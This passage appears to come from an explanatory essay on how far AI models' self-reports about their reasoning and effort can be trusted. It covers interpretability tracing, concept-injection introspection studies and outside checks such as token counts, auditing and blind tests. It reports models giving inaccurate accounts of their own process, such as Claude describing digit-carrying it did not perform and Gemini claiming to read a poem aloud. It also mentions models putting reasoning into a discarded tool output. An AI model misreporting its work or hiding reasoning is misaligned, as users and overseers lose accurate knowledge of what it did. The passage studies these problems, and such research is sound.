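Deleting the label means the software must process the whole text again, so the activations from the original run are lost. Steering would avoid this. Sheng and colleagues lengthened traces by adding a vector to a model's activations, and researchers could do the same while keeping the effort line identical in every run. They would stop all the traces at the same length and ask the model, with the original activations still in place, whether it was set to reason for longer than usual. A correct answer couldn't come from the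 prompt. If an outside model reading the same traces did worse, the answer probably didn't come from the wording of the traces either.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A model's account of how it reached an answer is the hardest kind of self-report to check, because someone has to find out independently what the model did. Anthropic researchers did this for the sum 36 + 59 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced one another as it answered in a single forward pass, and tested the connections by altering the features.

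Two calculations ran in parallel. One added something near 36 to something near 60 to get a total of about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, and determined that the sum ends in 5. Later features combined the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools. It said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The traced computation did not include these steps. The most likely explanation is that Claude learned to add by predicting the answers to sums and to explain addition by predicting explanations people had written, and nothing in training connected the two skills.

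The description explains addition correctly and would have helped a child who asked, but it is not evidence of what Claude did. Claude may have taken the question as a request for a justification, but a user who asks a model how it reached a decision can't tell whether the reply is a justification or an account of what the model did.

Models have even more room for invention when they describe creative work. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times". It could not have read anything aloud, and it wrote no reasoning trace in which it could have drafted or revised the poem.

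When a reasoning model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" in its trace and later says that it carried a digit, its report is better supported, because it can read the step in its own text and the answer may well depend on that step. The report is then accurate about the written procedure, but how the model got from "6 + 9" to "15" inside one forward pass remains hidden. High effort could therefore make descriptions of method more accurate by moving more of the method into text. But the hint experiments show that something that never appears in the trace can still change the answer.

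### Detecting planted concepts

Models seem to have some access to their own activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) tested this by adding a vector for a concept to a model's activations and asking whether the model noticed anything. To get the vector for "all caps", the researchers recorded the activations for a text in capital letters and subtracted those for a control text. They told the model that they might inject "thoughts" into its activations, and added the vector in only some trials.

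Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought and named it correctly. It did so before the vector had changed its output in any way that could have revealed the concept, so the information must have come from its activations. Even with the best layer and injection strength, it succeeded only about 20% of the time, and other models succeeded less often.

Grading needs care because a strong enough vector can make a model just say the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses rules that separate noticing a thought about a word from merely mentioning the word. For instance, the reply "Yes, I detect a [word]" suggests that the model is claiming to perceive the object itself rather than a thought about it.

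The wording of a prompt can also greatly change what a model reports about itself. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, then asked the model whether it had noticed an injection. It reported 0.3% of the injections. After it had read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Even when the model said no, its activations showed signs of detection, though these faded in the last layers.

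False alarms did not rise as much as detections, which suggests that the document did more than encourage the model to say yes. The model also identified the concepts better with the document. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine equally likely concepts was present, compared with 0.61 bits without the document. Perfect identification would carry log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, so even with the document the model was often wrong about which concept it had detected.

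These experiments make it harder to dismiss every self-report as imitation. But they involve a single strong signal that researchers planted, while effort is spread over thousands of tokens. A model that detects one planted concept in five is also far from reliable enough for a user to trust it when it says "I thought hard about this."

### Checking from outside

The billed token count is the most direct check on how much a model wrote. It doesn't show whether the tokens helped, which is the main point of Sun and colleagues' credence-good argument, and it can miss reasoning that happens elsewhere. *What Is Reasoning* describes older models that, with thinking switched off, wrote their thoughts into a command-line tool and discarded the output. The count may also be wrong. The user who posted the GPT-5.2 prompt claims that the usage figures omit reasoning at the "none" setting until it exceeds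 128 tokens, and another developer claims that GPT-5.6's figures count some reasoning more than once. OpenAI hasn't confirmed either claim.

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes training a model to estimate the number of hidden reasoning tokens from the problem, the answer and their lengths. An outside auditor could use such estimates to expose gross overcharging across many requests, but hardly on a single request, because trace length can differ more than sevenfold between attempts at the same problem and effort level, as in Chen and colleagues' geometry example.

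Waiting time is hard to interpret because it depends on both how much a model reasons and how fast its tokens are served. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 Extended thinking webchat has unworkably slow token (4 tps) generation*, a user saw ChatGPT's speed rise from 4 tokens per second to 14. A 7,200-token trace would take 30 minutes at the first speed and less than nine at the second. The user had also noticed "Heavy" thinking time fall from 30 minutes to 10 or 15, and correctly concluded that either faster serving or less reasoning could explain the drop.

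Blind performance tests measure what most users care about. A tester runs the same tasks at different settings or on different dates, and the grader doesn't know which run each answer came from. The main difficulty is sample size. aiscroll's *Smart Only at Launch?* reports that an independent tracker recorded a fall in GPT-5.4's pass rate at the xhigh setting from 58% to 50% between 6 and 9 March 2026. The 95% confidence intervals, 44–71% and 37–63%, match a sample of 50 tasks, so the fall amounts to four tasks. Reliably detecting a real drop of that size would take about 600 independent attempts on each date.

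A test can also confirm a decline without finding its cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that when OpenAI investigated complaints that Codex had got worse, with full access to its own systems, it found no single large fault, only several smaller ones and some gradual shifts in behaviour. The employee who defended GPT-5.2's speed-up argued that tests would easily catch OpenAI degrading the models it sells to developers. That seems right, but the argument is less reassuring for ChatGPT users, because OpenAI can change their prompts, tools and default thinking time.

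Researchers can check a model's description of its method only by looking inside the model. Tracing a circuit, as Anthropic did for 36 + 59, takes skilled work on each example. Newer tools translate activations into text, which is faster and can pick up things the model never writes. But a model also generates the translation, which can be fluent but wrong, so researchers still have to alter the activations and see whether the behaviour changes as the translation implies. Users of closed models can't run these tools because they have no access to the activations.
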